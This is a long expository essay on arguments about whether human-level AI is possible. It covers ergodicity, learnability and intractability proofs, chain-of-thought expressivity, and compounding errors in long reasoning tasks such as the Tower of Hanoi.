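$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T X(t)\,dt=E[X]$$

Rolling a fair die is ergodic. One person who rolls it a million times will average about 3.5, and so will a million people who roll it once each.

Landgrebe and Smith take their example of a non-ergodic process from Peters (2019), in *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*. In each round of a gamble, a coin toss decides whether a player's wealth grows by half or shrinks by 40 percent. The average of the two factors is

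$$\tfrac12\times1.5+\tfrac12\times0.6=1.05$$

so the average wealth of all possible players grows by 5 percent a round. But a typical player wins about half the time, and one win and one loss together multiply wealth by $1.5\times0.6=0.9$. That works out at $\sqrt{0.9}\approx0.949$ per round, a loss of about 5 percent.

Suppose everyone starts with \$100. After two rounds a player has \$225, \$90, \$90 or \$36, with equal probability. The average is \$110.25, yet three players in four have lost money. After 100 rounds a few extremely lucky players bring the average to about \$13,000, while the typical player has about 52 cents.

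The gamble shows that an average over many cases can be a bad guide to what will happen in one case over time. But a non-ergodic process can still be easy to model, since a few lines of arithmetic describe this one completely. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) explains that in gambles of this kind the growth of the logarithm of wealth is ergodic. Here each round adds 0.405 to the logarithm or subtracts 0.511, and the average change is about −0.053, both for one player over time and across all players. Landgrebe and Smith accept that this gamble is simple, but say it does not generalise to real complex systems, which lack recurring patterns. If so, the obstacle to modelling is the lack of patterns, and non-ergodicity alone is weak evidence that a system cannot be modelled.

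Non-ergodicity is also different from unpredictability. For example, half the coins in a bag might have two heads and the other half two tails. You draw one and toss it repeatedly. Over all possible draws, half the tosses come up heads, but your own coin gives only heads or only tails, so the process is non-ergodic. Yet after a single toss you can predict all the others. Tosses of an ordinary coin are ergodic, but nobody can predict them.

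### Training error and future error

Landgrebe and Smith use ergodicity to argue that machines cannot learn enough from the past. A training program looks for a model $f$ with a low average penalty on $n$ examples:

$$\hat R_n(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ is the right answer, and $\ell$ is the penalty for the model's answer. Users care about the average penalty on the cases the model will be given later. With enough examples, the training error (or the error on separate test examples) can be a reliable guide to this future error, provided that the examples and the later cases come from the same probability distribution. If they don't, which is called distribution shift, the guarantee no longer holds. A program that predicted a restaurant's customer numbers from its records up to 2019 might have had a tiny training error and still have been badly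 wrong in April 2020.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so the future will always differ from the training data. This does not follow from non-ergodicity. Peters's gamble is non-ergodic, yet its odds never change, so past rounds are a perfect guide to the chances in the next one. Language, technology and habits do change, but for other reasons. Such changes mean that a trained model is no longer guaranteed to work, not that it is certain to fail. The lockdown that ruined the forecast of customers would not have affected a program that read the waiters' handwriting.

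Some of their more specific claims have held up poorly. In 2022 they thought it impossible even to begin collecting the data to train a network whose responses would suit any given conversation as a whole. ChatGPT appeared the same year. Rapaport (2023), a computer scientist at Smith's university, remarks in his review, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, that ChatGPT arguably gives such responses, though he denies that it understands them.

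Landgrebe and Smith (2026) predict that machines will not cope with sequences of tokens that are absent from their training material. Taken literally, this is already false. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ sequences of 20 tokens, and training texts contain only trillions of tokens. Most of those sequences are nonsense, but so many make sense that nearly every long question a user types is new. Perhaps they mean sequences of an entirely new kind, which would be a more serious claim. They attribute much of the models' apparent success to compromised benchmarks, but concede that bad tests would not prove their thesis.

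### Networks that can approximate any function

Supporters of neural networks often appeal to the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik and two colleagues proved in 1989. It applies to networks with a single layer of units between input and output. For any continuous function $f$, any closed and bounded domain $K$, and any tolerance $\varepsilon$ above zero, there is a network $g$ such that

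$$\sup_{x\in K}|f(x)-g(x)|<\varepsilon$$

In words, the network's error is smaller than $\varepsilon$ everywhere in the domain.

This works, roughly, because each unit in the middle layer can produce a steep step, and the output adds the steps together. A staircase of 100 steps can stay within about 0.01 of the curve $y=x^2$ between 0 and 1, and more steps bring it closer. So if intelligent behaviour is a continuous function from what people perceive to what they do, some network can approximate it.

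Landgrebe and Smith give three answers. The theorem proves that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it. It covers fixed functions on bounded domains, but the natural world is open and changing. It also assumes that there is a stable function to approximate, which they doubt.

They are right about training, which is also why Guerzhoy turned many sceptical arguments into claims about learnability. Their other two answers are weaker. A camera has a fixed number of pixels, each with a limited range of brightness, so its pictures form a bounded domain whatever happens in front of it. A stable function can also give changing answers if recent events are among its inputs. For example, the fixed rule "look up last night's result and report it" gives the correct reply to "Who won last night?" every day, even though that reply changes.

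### Simulating a brain

A more ambitious counter-argument starts from physics. The Church-Turing thesis concerns only what a person can do by rote. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a much stronger principle, that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finitely realizable physical system. This is now usually called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. Deutsch had a quantum computer in mind, because a Turing machine cannot simulate quantum systems in the strict sense he intended. If the brain is a finitely realizable physical system, a computer could in principle simulate it.

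Landgrebe and Smith correctly reply that the principle is a conjecture. They add that a simulation would need the brain's equations and its exact starting state, and they put the number of interacting particles at about $10^{26}$. Storing just one byte for each would fill 100 trillion one-terabyte disks, and nobody could take the measurements. Even much simpler brains have proved hard to simulate. Biologists published the wiring of the 302 nerve cells of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, and 30 years later nobody could reproduce the worm's full behaviour from it.

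Their last reply is that even an exact simulation would follow only one history of a non-ergodic system, so it would not be a predictive model of an open environment. But a real brain also follows only one history and cannot reliably predict its environment either. A simulation that did everything the brain does would cope equally well.

Landgrebe and Smith claim that nobody can obtain the equations and starting state of a complex system, not that its behaviour would be uncomputable if someone did. Rapaport's main criticism is that this kind of "cannot" differs from mathematical impossibility. In his view, Landgrebe and Smith assert in their book that no mathematics could ever model complex systems, but they give evidence only that no known mathematics can.

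The book cites the proof that no algorithm can solve the halting problem as an example of mathematical impossibility. Rapaport objects that it offers no comparable proof about complex systems. Instead, it says that leading figures such as the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg have ruled out the revolution in mathematics needed to model such systems. Rapaport answers that physicists before Newton and Leibniz might have said the same about calculus.

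### How people cope

The most serious difficulty for Landgrebe and Smith is that people also learn from the past and live in the same changing world as machines. If distribution shift makes it impossible for machines to learn enough, people cannot learn enough either. To avoid this conclusion, Landgrebe and Smith must show that people can cope with distribution shift in a way that machines cannot.

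Simon reconstructs part of Landgrebe and Smith's case as a "coping argument": we cope in a world full of complex systems; if our brains were computers, we could cope only by modelling some of those systems adequately; no computer can model them adequately; so our brains are not computers. Landgrebe and Smith deny that this is their argument, but Simon's reply still applies to their position. He thinks people get by with rules of thumb rather than mastering complex systems, and computers can follow rules of thumb too. For example, nobody knows whether it will be raining on your street at three o'clock a month from now, so you pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella. Similarly, most investors fail to beat the stock market.

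Landgrebe and Smith answer that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this intelligence. They have also given the example of a foraging parrot that masters a new situation without trial and error.

It isn't clear what counts as preparation. If being unprepared means only that the person or parrot has never met this exact situation, a language model that answers a new question is equally unprepared. If it means that no earlier learning helps, people are hardly ever unprepared. A doctor who treated a Covid-19 patient in early 2020 had never seen the disease, but had probably seen a lot of pneumonia. Newborn babies have had the least preparation, and they cope worst. Natural selection shaped the parrot's brain over the millions of years its ancestors spent looking for food.

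But if people really do cope without modelling the world, perhaps a machine can too. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees through storms that nobody forecast, because it turns the heating on whenever the room gets too cold. Landgrebe and Smith could say that this rule is itself a mathematical model, since computers run nothing else. Even so, it is not a model of the weather. Their argument uses "model" both for the exact procedures that computers run and for the accurate descriptions of brains and their surroundings that nobody can build.

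### Must a machine copy the brain to outperform it?

The other half of Simon's reconstruction is an "emulation argument", in which our brains are too complex to model adequately, so nobody can emulate them in a computer, and therefore they are not computers. Simon replies that copying a particular thing is different from producing another thing of the same type. Forecasters cannot say far in advance exactly which houses a hurricane will hit, but they can simulate a realistic hurricane. Similarly, a program might have human-level intelligence even if no program could predict all of one person's choices. He compares this to the SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine that musicians used to make music even though it could not reproduce the fine timing of human drummers.

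Landgrebe and Smith (2023) say in *Why machines do not understand* that machines can at best emulate the mind partially, as a weather forecast partially emulates the weather. This comparison does not show that machines cannot surpass people, because even partial forecasts are much better than anything a person could produce by looking at the sky. In 2023 Google DeepMind reported that GraphCast, a network trained on about 40 years of weather data, had beaten the leading conventional forecasting system on 90 percent of 1,380 measures. Neither GraphCast nor any person can predict the rain on a particular street a month ahead, but a machine surpasses people at a task if it makes fewer or smaller errors than they do. Rapaport makes the same point about self-driving cars, which need to be safer than human drivers but not perfectly safe.

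The weakest step in Landgrebe and Smith's argument is the claim that engineers must emulate the system behind human intelligence. They support it by pointing out that drugs and diseases that disturb only part of the brain can impair thought. This shows that human thinking depends on those parts of the brain, but a machine might think without them. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." A bird with damaged feathers flies badly, but aeroplanes fly without feathers.

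Nobody modelled a champion's brain to build AlphaGo, yet Landgrebe and Smith accept that it plays Go better than people do. They reply that it is narrow and cannot solve new kinds of problems. That is fair, but it is no reason to think a machine with broader abilities would have to copy a brain.

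## Whether human-level behaviour can be learned from examples

Engineers who cannot copy a brain can still train a machine on examples of what people do. In 2024 the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five co-authors published what they called a formal proof that this will not produce a human-like machine in any realistic amount of time. The dispute over their proof concerns a difficulty that every learner faces, which is that examples alone never determine the right answer in a new case.

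### Why learning needs assumptions

Suppose a rule answers yes or no to every string of ten bits (zeros and ones). There are $2^{10}=1{,}024$ such strings. A learner sees the rule's answers for 1,000 of them and has to guess the other 24. Each of the 24 could be a yes or a no, so $2^{24}$ rules, about 16.8 million, agree with everything the learner has seen. Exactly half of these rules answer yes to any given unseen string, so the learner has no reason to prefer either answer, even after seeing almost 98 percent of the cases.

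The no-free-lunch theorems generalise this example. In the simplest version, you average a learner's accuracy on unseen inputs over all possible yes-or-no rules, giving each rule the same weight. Every learner then scores exactly 50 percent, whether it is a neural network, a coin flip or a program that always predicts the opposite of the pattern so far. So a learner that beats chance on some rules must do worse than chance on others.

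But nobody has to learn a rule drawn at random from all possible rules. Suppose the learner assumes the answer depends only on how many of the ten bits are ones. There are 11 possible counts, so only $2^{11}=2{,}048$ rules remain, and 11 examples, one for each count, determine all 1,024 answers. Researchers call a built-in preference for some patterns over others an inductive bias. An inductive bias can be wrong. If the real rule is "yes when the first bit is a one", this learner will get at least 386 of the 1,024 strings wrong, however many examples it sees.

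Convolutional networks, which engineers use for images, have a bias of this kind. They apply the same small pattern detectors to every part of a picture, so a network that has learned to spot an ear on the left can also spot one on the right. This suits photographs, because an ear looks much the same wherever it appears. Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that a good model exists for any particular computable rule, even though no model is best for all rules. A theorem about all possible rules cannot settle whether a given bias suits the actual world, because that depends on what the world is like.

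### Dr Ingenia's problem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept for the sake of argument that human thought is a kind of computation. If it is, some possible program would behave like a person, and they ask whether anyone could find it by training.

"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" describes an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, and makes the job as easy as possible. Ingenia can collect any number of examples of how people behave in particular situations, with no errors or sampling bias, and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. To succeed, the method needs only a small chance of producing a program that is slightly better than random guessing.

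In the formal version, a situation $s$ is a string of $n$ bits. $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, and $B_s$ contains the ones that a person might show in situation $s$. Ingenia can draw examples from a distribution $\mathcal D$ of situations and behaviours, and has a limit $K$ on the length of the program. Let $c=|B_s|/|B|$ be the success rate of random guessing, and let $p_A$ be the probability that a program $A$ responds to a randomly drawn situation as a person might. The problem, called AI-by-Learning, is to find, with probability at least $\delta(n)$, a program within the length limit for which

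$$p_A\ge c+\varepsilon(n)$$

If there are eight possible behaviours and a person might show two of them in each situation, random guessing succeeds 25 percent of the time, and $A$ has to beat that by $\varepsilon(n)$. Both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than one divided by some power of $n$. With $\varepsilon(n)=1/n^2$ and situations of 100 bits, a success rate of 25.01 percent would be enough.

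Van Rooij and her co-authors conclude that even this is intractable. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. At size 100, a method that takes $n^2$ steps needs 10,000 steps, while one that takes $2^n$ steps would take about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second. AI-by-Learning is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can quickly check. That would contradict the widely believed conjecture that P ≠ NP.

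The proof starts from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed to be NP-hard in 2022. You receive examples, each consisting of a string of bits and a yes-or-no answer, along with a promise that one of two things is true. Either a fast program of limited length predicts every answer, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to decide which is true. The two cases can be hard to tell apart, because answers that come from a short rule can look like coin tosses to anyone who doesn't know the rule, as the output of a good cipher does.

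Now suppose that Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. Anyone could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the answers as behaviours, and run the method on the examples.
2. Test the resulting program on fresh examples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the most accurate program.
4. If that program clearly beats chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

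If a perfect program exists, the method will almost certainly produce a program that beats chance, given enough attempts. If no program of that length beats chance, the method cannot produce one that does. So a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, and Hirahara's result rules this out unless the common belief about NP-hard problems is wrong.

### What van Rooij and her co-authors infer

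Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that nobody can claim human-level AI is inevitable, and that any system engineers build in the next few decades will be a "decoy". They argue that companies train their models in months, so the models cannot be solutions to an intractable problem and must be wrong "in exponentially many situations". In their view, anyone who finds a model very human-like has not tested it critically enough. The researchers extend this conclusion to single capacities such as language, reasoning and perception, and add that building a mind piece by piece would not help, because putting the pieces together would then be intractable.

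A program can be wrong in exponentially many situations and still be right 99 percent of the time. If situations are 100 bits long, there are about $10^{30}$ of them, so such a program is wrong in about $10^{28}$, and that number doubles with every extra bit.

Their claim that existing systems also miss the theorem's low standard is very hard to believe. Suppose the behaviours are typed replies of 100 characters or fewer. Nearly all such strings are gibberish, so random guessing almost never produces anything a person would type. A program that always typed "I don't know" would do far better than random guessing, because people say that in a fair number of situations. If even this program meets the standard, a proof that no fast method can meet it cannot be about human conversation.

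### Two meanings of one letter

Guerzhoy traces the fault to a change in the meaning of $\mathcal D$. When van Rooij and her co-authors introduce the problem, $\mathcal D$ stands for the situations people meet and what they do in them. In the proof, it stands for any distribution from which a program can quickly draw examples, and their appendix requires the learning method to work "regardless of the distribution". The first step of the procedure above runs the method on Hirahara's examples, which need not resemble anything people do. A method that learned human behaviour very well might fail on those examples, in which case it would be useless for Perfect-vs-Chance and there would be no contradiction.

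Guerzhoy accepts that the proof can work if the learning method has to handle every distribution. In that case, though, it shows only that no fast method can learn every rule that a fast program could follow, which computer scientists have essentially known since the 1980s. Human behaviour is far more regular than an arbitrary distribution. Records of people's chess games, for example, contain almost no illegal moves, so a learner can rule out most conceivable distributions of moves from the start.

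Guerzhoy's most vivid argument is that the proof would work equally well for tasks that computers already do. The proof uses no fact about people, so you could replace human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by what they show, and "prove" that nobody can train a program to label them. Alex Krizhevsky and two colleagues trained a convolutional network to do this in 2012. The same reasoning would also make it intractable to tell whether the average brightness of a picture is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is certainly easy. Guerzhoy adds this second example in case someone answers that Krizhevsky and his colleagues somehow succeeded at an intractable task.

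Children learn to behave like the people around them, largely from examples, which raises a similar problem for the theorem. If human thought is computation, as van Rooij and her co-authors grant, then a child's brain runs a learning method, and Ingenia may use any method, including that one. If the theorem applied to actual human behaviour, it would imply that children cannot learn to talk. A defender could reply that children are born with structure that guides their learning, as the linguist Noam Chomsky has long argued about grammar. That is plausible, but inborn structure is an inductive bias, so the defender would be conceding that some bias makes human behaviour learnable.

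### Hard in the worst case and hard in practice

If a problem is NP-hard, no method is fast on all its instances (assuming P ≠ NP), but many individual instances may be easy. Guerzhoy draws a comparison with satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether all the conditions in a list, such as "A or B or not C", can be true together. No known method is fast on every list, but a fast method exists for lists in which each condition mentions only two statements. "A or B" means that if A is false then B is true, so a computer can follow the chain of such consequences and look for a contradiction. To show that a particular list is hard, you have to examine that list.

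In complexity theory, a single fixed target cannot be intractable, because there is always a method that ignores the examples and prints the right program. That method counts as existing even if nobody knows what the program is. Only a family of problems can be intractable, so anyone who claims that learning human behaviour is intractable has to say which family human behaviour belongs to and why no method is fast on the whole family. Even then, human behaviour might be one of the easy members.

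People routinely solve large instances of NP-hard problems. One such problem is finding the shortest route through a set of points, and in 2006 a team found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no shorter one exists. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, goes too far in concluding that complexity theory has no practical bearing on what AI or people can do. Banks rely on codes that appear to be hard to break in nearly every case, not just the worst one, and AI has not changed that. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, describes a world in which AI and other advances bring most of the benefits that P = NP would bring, while the codes remain unbreakable. Cryptographers design codes to be hard to break, but there is no comparable reason to expect human conversation to be computationally hard.

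### What a repaired proof would need

Guerzhoy doesn't rule out a better proof, but he thinks it would face serious obstacles. One is that it would need an exact mathematical definition of "human-like", and van Rooij and her co-authors describe $\mathcal D$ only as what people do. A valid proof would have to turn every instance of a known hard problem into a case of learning human behaviour, and nobody can do that without an exact description of that behaviour.

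A sceptic might instead look for some part of human behaviour that is unlearnable. People can carry out any algorithm with pencil and paper, so their behaviour may include some algorithms that cannot be learned from examples. Guerzhoy replies that people write down intermediate steps because they can hold so little in their heads. Including those steps in the training data may make learning much easier, and leaving them out may make the test unfair. For example, nobody can learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key used only once, so failing at this does not make a machine less intelligent than a person. It is also unclear whether people ever carry out truly arbitrary algorithms. They may mostly use known ones, which a machine could learn from written versions.

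The proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, because a method whose bias suits human behaviour might succeed where a blind search would be hopeless. Neerlandistiek (2024), reporting on a talk by van Rooij, gives the theorem with the proviso "without additional assumptions on the class of models", which is missing from the abstract of the 2024 paper. The proviso matters because restricting the class of models is one kind of inductive bias, so the qualified theorem leaves open whether a well-chosen restriction would make the problem easy. In the paper, Ingenia can restrict the search to neural networks, but the proof still requires success on every distribution. Guerzhoy concedes that people may never find a bias that suits general intelligence.

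### The state of the dispute

Guerzhoy's rebuttal appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. Van Rooij and her co-authors do not appear to have published a reply. The closest thing to one is a point Guerzhoy finds in their paper and in a social media post by van Rooij, that the distributions in the proof are not completely arbitrary because a program must be able to draw examples from them quickly. That restriction is sensible, since people also act quickly, but it excludes far too few distributions. A program can also quickly produce strings that no person would write, or the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input in a way designed so that nobody can reverse it.

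Van Rooij still holds to the conclusion. When she and Olivia Guest published a paper in 2026 warning psychologists against replacing human participants with AI systems, she said in Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI* that technology companies could not train a system to human-level cognition, or even get close, whatever resources they had. Much of the paper's advice doesn't depend on the theorem. Guest points out that people used tables to predict the tides long before anyone could explain them, so a model can predict what people will say without explaining it.

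The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Both accept that fast programs can follow some rules that no fast method can learn from examples, and that nobody has proved human-level AI is inevitable. Guerzhoy says he has not proved human behaviour learnable. Van Rooij and her co-authors are right that anyone who claims training is bound to succeed needs a method that provably works in a realistic time. But an engineer who only expects to succeed doesn't need a proof, just as the people who trained the ImageNet network didn't need one. The theorem gives that engineer no particular reason to expect failure, because it applies equally to human behaviour and to the brightness of a photograph.

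### The argument from evolution

Guerzhoy argues that if producing creatures that talk is intractable, then either P = NP or such creatures arose on Earth by an exponentially unlikely chance. He prefers the first explanation because some experts already doubt that P ≠ NP.

Luck is hard to rule out as an explanation for human intelligence. Our own existence is only weak evidence that intelligence arises easily, because however rare intelligent life is, anyone who asks how it arose must live on a planet that has it. Guerzhoy mentions this possible selection effect, and the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discussed it in 2012. They noted that the intelligence of other animals is better evidence, because crows and octopuses did not have to become clever for people to exist. But neither animal does mathematics, so the last steps to human thought could still have been a fluke.

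Evolution had billions of years and a whole planet, but an exponential search would have needed far more. About $10^{30}$ new bacterial cells form on Earth each year, or about $10^{40}$ over four billion years if the rate is constant. A stretch of DNA 100 letters long has $4^{100}$ possible sequences, or about $10^{60}$. So evolution cannot have found the human brain by trying every possible sequence. It must have proceeded by small changes that were mostly useful or at least harmless, which suggests that the problem has a structure that a gradual search can exploit.

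Training is also a gradual search that makes many small changes to a large number of settings and keeps those that help, and nobody needs to understand the result. But evolution had no examples of human behaviour to match. It selected organisms by whether they reproduced, which is closer to reinforcement learning than to imitation. Van Rooij could use this difference to defend her argument, because evolution only had to produce some intelligent creature, while Ingenia has to match a given one. Similarly, writing down some 100-digit number is much easier than guessing the one another person has in mind.

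This defence of the theorem is good, but it limits the theorem to machines that imitate people. A machine could surpass human thought without behaving like a person. During its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo made a move that it estimated a human player would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing, and the move helped it win.

Evolution also differs from training in a way that favours the sceptics, because it did not produce a finished adult mind. The human genome has about three billion letters, or some 750 megabytes of information, which is too little to list the connections in an adult brain, which number on the order of 100 trillion. The genes must instead supply a plan for growing a brain that learns the rest. Evolution therefore resembles the decades engineers spent searching for good network designs and training methods more than it resembles a single training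 run. The resulting brain learns from far less data than present models do. A child may hear 100 million words by early adolescence, whereas language models train on trillions of tokens. The human brain proves that a learner with the right inductive bias is physically possible, but it does not show that today's networks have that bias.

Engineers have some advantages that evolution lacked. A training program calculates which way to change each weight in a network to reduce the penalty, while natural selection could act only on whether a whole organism survived and reproduced. Engineers can also train on what people have already written, including their mathematics and science. Experiments are needed to show how far these advantages make up for a poorer inductive bias.

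## Reasoning in many small steps

Van Rooij's theorem is about whether training can find a program that behaves like a person. Even if training finds one, that program could still fail. Some critics think a model that writes one token at a time must break down on long problems, either because it computes too little for each token or because small mistakes accumulate.

### What a transformer can compute at once

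Nearly all language models are transformers, networks built from a fixed number of attention layers. The fixed number matters when, for example, a model has to track a ball hidden under one of five cups. The model reads a list of swaps ("cups 1 and 4, then cups 2 and 3", and so on) and must say where the ball ends up. Each swap's effect on the ball depends on all the swaps before it. If the model must answer at once, it has the same number of layers for 10,000 swaps as for ten.

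*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) builds on earlier proofs that a transformer answering without intermediate steps can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. TC⁰ consists of the problems that circuits can solve with the same number of layers however long the input is. Each unit in such a circuit checks whether enough of its inputs are on, and the number of units grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Adding, multiplying and sorting numbers are all in TC⁰. Unless a widely believed conjecture is false, TC⁰ does not include following the ball or deciding whether a driver can get from one place to another along one-way streets.

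These proofs concern inputs of unlimited length. A network could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which reduces 1,000 swaps to a single rearrangement in ten rounds. A model with 100 layers might therefore follow the ball through any list a person is likely to type, if training had taught it this method.

### What changes when the model writes steps down

With a chain of thought, a model can write down where the ball is after each swap. Each note depends only on the previous note and the next swap, so a few layers are enough to compute it, however long the list is.

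Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much such notes help. Let $n$ be the length of the input and $t(n)$ the number of tokens the model may write before answering. $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ is the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve in this way. They prove that

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n))\subseteq\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))\subseteq\mathsf{SPACE}(t(n)+\log n)$$

$\mathsf{TIME}$ stands for the problems a Turing machine can solve in roughly that many steps, and $\mathsf{SPACE}$ for the problems it can solve with roughly that many squares of tape. The left side means that a transformer that writes roughly $t(n)$ tokens can do whatever a Turing machine does in $t(n)$ steps.

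| Tokens written before the answer | For an input of 1,000 tokens | What some transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to $\log n$ | About 10 | At most slightly more |
| Proportional to $n$ | About 1,000 | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of states can, such as following the ball |
| Up to a fixed power of $n$ | A million for $n^2$ | Exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve in such a time, the class P |

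The proof shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine without a tape. Each token the transformer writes records the machine's new state, the symbol written and the direction of the move. The transformer adds up all the moves so far to find the current square, then uses attention to look up the last token written at that square, which gives the symbol the machine scans next. But attention produces averages, so the same square appears as a different fraction at different points in the text. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with a small calculation, the layer-norm hash, that makes two such fractions match if and only if they stand for the same square.

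*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) states that transformers can imitate any Turing machine if there is no limit on the length of the chain. So the fixed number of layers is no reason to think language models are weaker in principle than other computers. In practice, the chain may be too long to write. Merrill and Sabharwal think running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps would probably be impractical.

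Their proof also assumes, among other things, an idealised form of attention and numbers whose precision grows slowly with the length of the text. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a related result by Li and colleagues, who showed that networks of fixed precision can use a chain of thought to solve inherently serial problems that would otherwise need a growing number of layers.

A more important limitation comes from the word "some" in the definition of $\mathsf{CoT}$. Like the universal approximation theorem, the theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) gives a proof that training can find them in certain simplified settings. Nobody has a comparable proof for mathematics or medicine, where people seldom write down all their steps for a model to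 copy. Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or mainly makes a model use the ones it has.

### LeCun's argument from compounding errors

The transformer that imitates a Turing machine never makes a slip, whereas real language models do. In talks from 2023 onwards, Yann LeCun argued that this makes them unreliable over long answers, and that only a different design would fix it. His argument has four steps:

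1. Every step the model writes has some chance of taking it away from all the correct answers.
2. This chance is the same at each step and doesn't depend on what happened at the others.
3. A model that has gone wrong never gets back to a correct answer.
4. So if each step succeeds with probability $p$, all $n$ steps succeed with probability $p^n$, which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows.

The length that a model completes half the time follows from setting $p^n$ equal to one half:

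$$n_{1/2}=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}\approx\frac{0.69}{1-p}$$

| Success per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | about 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | about 6,931 steps |

LeCun is right that, on these premises, any imperfect model will fail if the task is long enough. But the table also shows that raising accuracy per step from 99 to 99.9 percent, which hardly changes the score on a test of single steps, lets a model manage tasks ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a study of how long models can keep carrying out simple instructions, takes its title from this effect.

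The formula would also apply to people if its premises were true of them. An accountant who makes one slip in every thousand entries would almost never produce a correct set of books for a large company. Accountants can produce correct books because they check their totals and colleagues check their work, so the third premise is false of them. Experiments are needed to find out whether it is true of language models.

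### A puzzle with a thousand moves

The Tower of Hanoi is convenient for such experiments because its length is easy to adjust. Disks of different sizes are stacked on one of three pegs, from the largest at the bottom to the smallest at the top. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move $n$ disks, you move the top $n-1$ out of the way, move the largest, and then move the others back on top of it. This takes $2^n-1$ moves, so ten disks take 1,023. By the compounding formula, a model that gets 99.9 percent of its moves right would finish 36 percent of the time. At 99 percent, it would finish about once in 29,000 attempts.

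In June 2025 researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which used this puzzle and three others. They compared pairs of similar models, such as DeepSeek's R1 and V3, one trained to write a long chain of thought and one not. They made the puzzles harder by adding disks, checkers, blocks or passengers. On the easiest puzzles the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models, or better, and used fewer tokens. On puzzles of medium difficulty the reasoning models did better. On the hardest ones both kinds scored zero. Models still failed on the hardest versions of the Tower of Hanoi when they were given the procedure for solving it. The researchers concluded that the reasoning models had the same fundamental limitations as the others and only reached them on harder puzzles.

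*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author thanks the model Claude Opus for most of the writing, raises three objections. The longest solutions did not fit within the limit on how much the models could write. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, because a boat that holds three people cannot get six or more pairs of passengers across under the rules, yet the researchers counted every failure on them against the models. The number of moves is a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is.

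The objection that some of the puzzles were unsolvable is correct, and this was an embarrassing error in the original paper, but it affects only one of the four kinds of puzzle. The output limit explains less of the models' failure than the comment suggests. The models could write about 64,000 tokens. At ten tokens a move, the Tower of Hanoi solution for ten disks takes about 10,000 tokens, and the list of moves alone exceeds the limit only from about 13 disks.

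The compounding formula gives a simpler explanation of the Tower of Hanoi scores. The researchers made 25 attempts at each size, and a model that gets 99 percent of its moves right would almost certainly fail all 25 at ten disks. So a drop to zero at that size is no sign that the model stopped reasoning. But the formula can't explain why models often went wrong within about five moves in river-crossing puzzles with short solutions. Those puzzles require the player to search for a good move, while the Tower of Hanoi is tedious once you know the method. This supports the comment's claim that length and difficulty are different.

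The comment also reports that models could write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They could therefore state the method correctly and still fail to carry out all 32,767 moves themselves, as most people would. The program is a common textbook exercise, so this result doesn't show that the models could have discovered the method.

### Catching errors and outvoting them

LeCun's third premise is false whenever a model notices and corrects a mistake, as reasoning models often do. If a model errs at 1 percent of steps but corrects nine out of ten errors, only 0.1 percent of its steps leave an uncorrected error. The model then has an even chance of completing a task of 693 steps, up from 69 without corrections.

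An outside check can help even more. Suppose a model solves one kind of problem in only 1 percent of its attempts, but a program can recognise a correct solution, as proof checkers can in mathematics. After 300 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is $1-0.99^{300}$, or about 95 percent.

Where no check exists, the model can repeat each step and take a vote. Suppose a model gets 99 percent of its moves right in the Tower of Hanoi, and makes each move three times independently. The majority is wrong only if at least two of the three tries are wrong, which has a probability of

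$$3(0.01)^2(0.99)+(0.01)^3\approx0.0003$$

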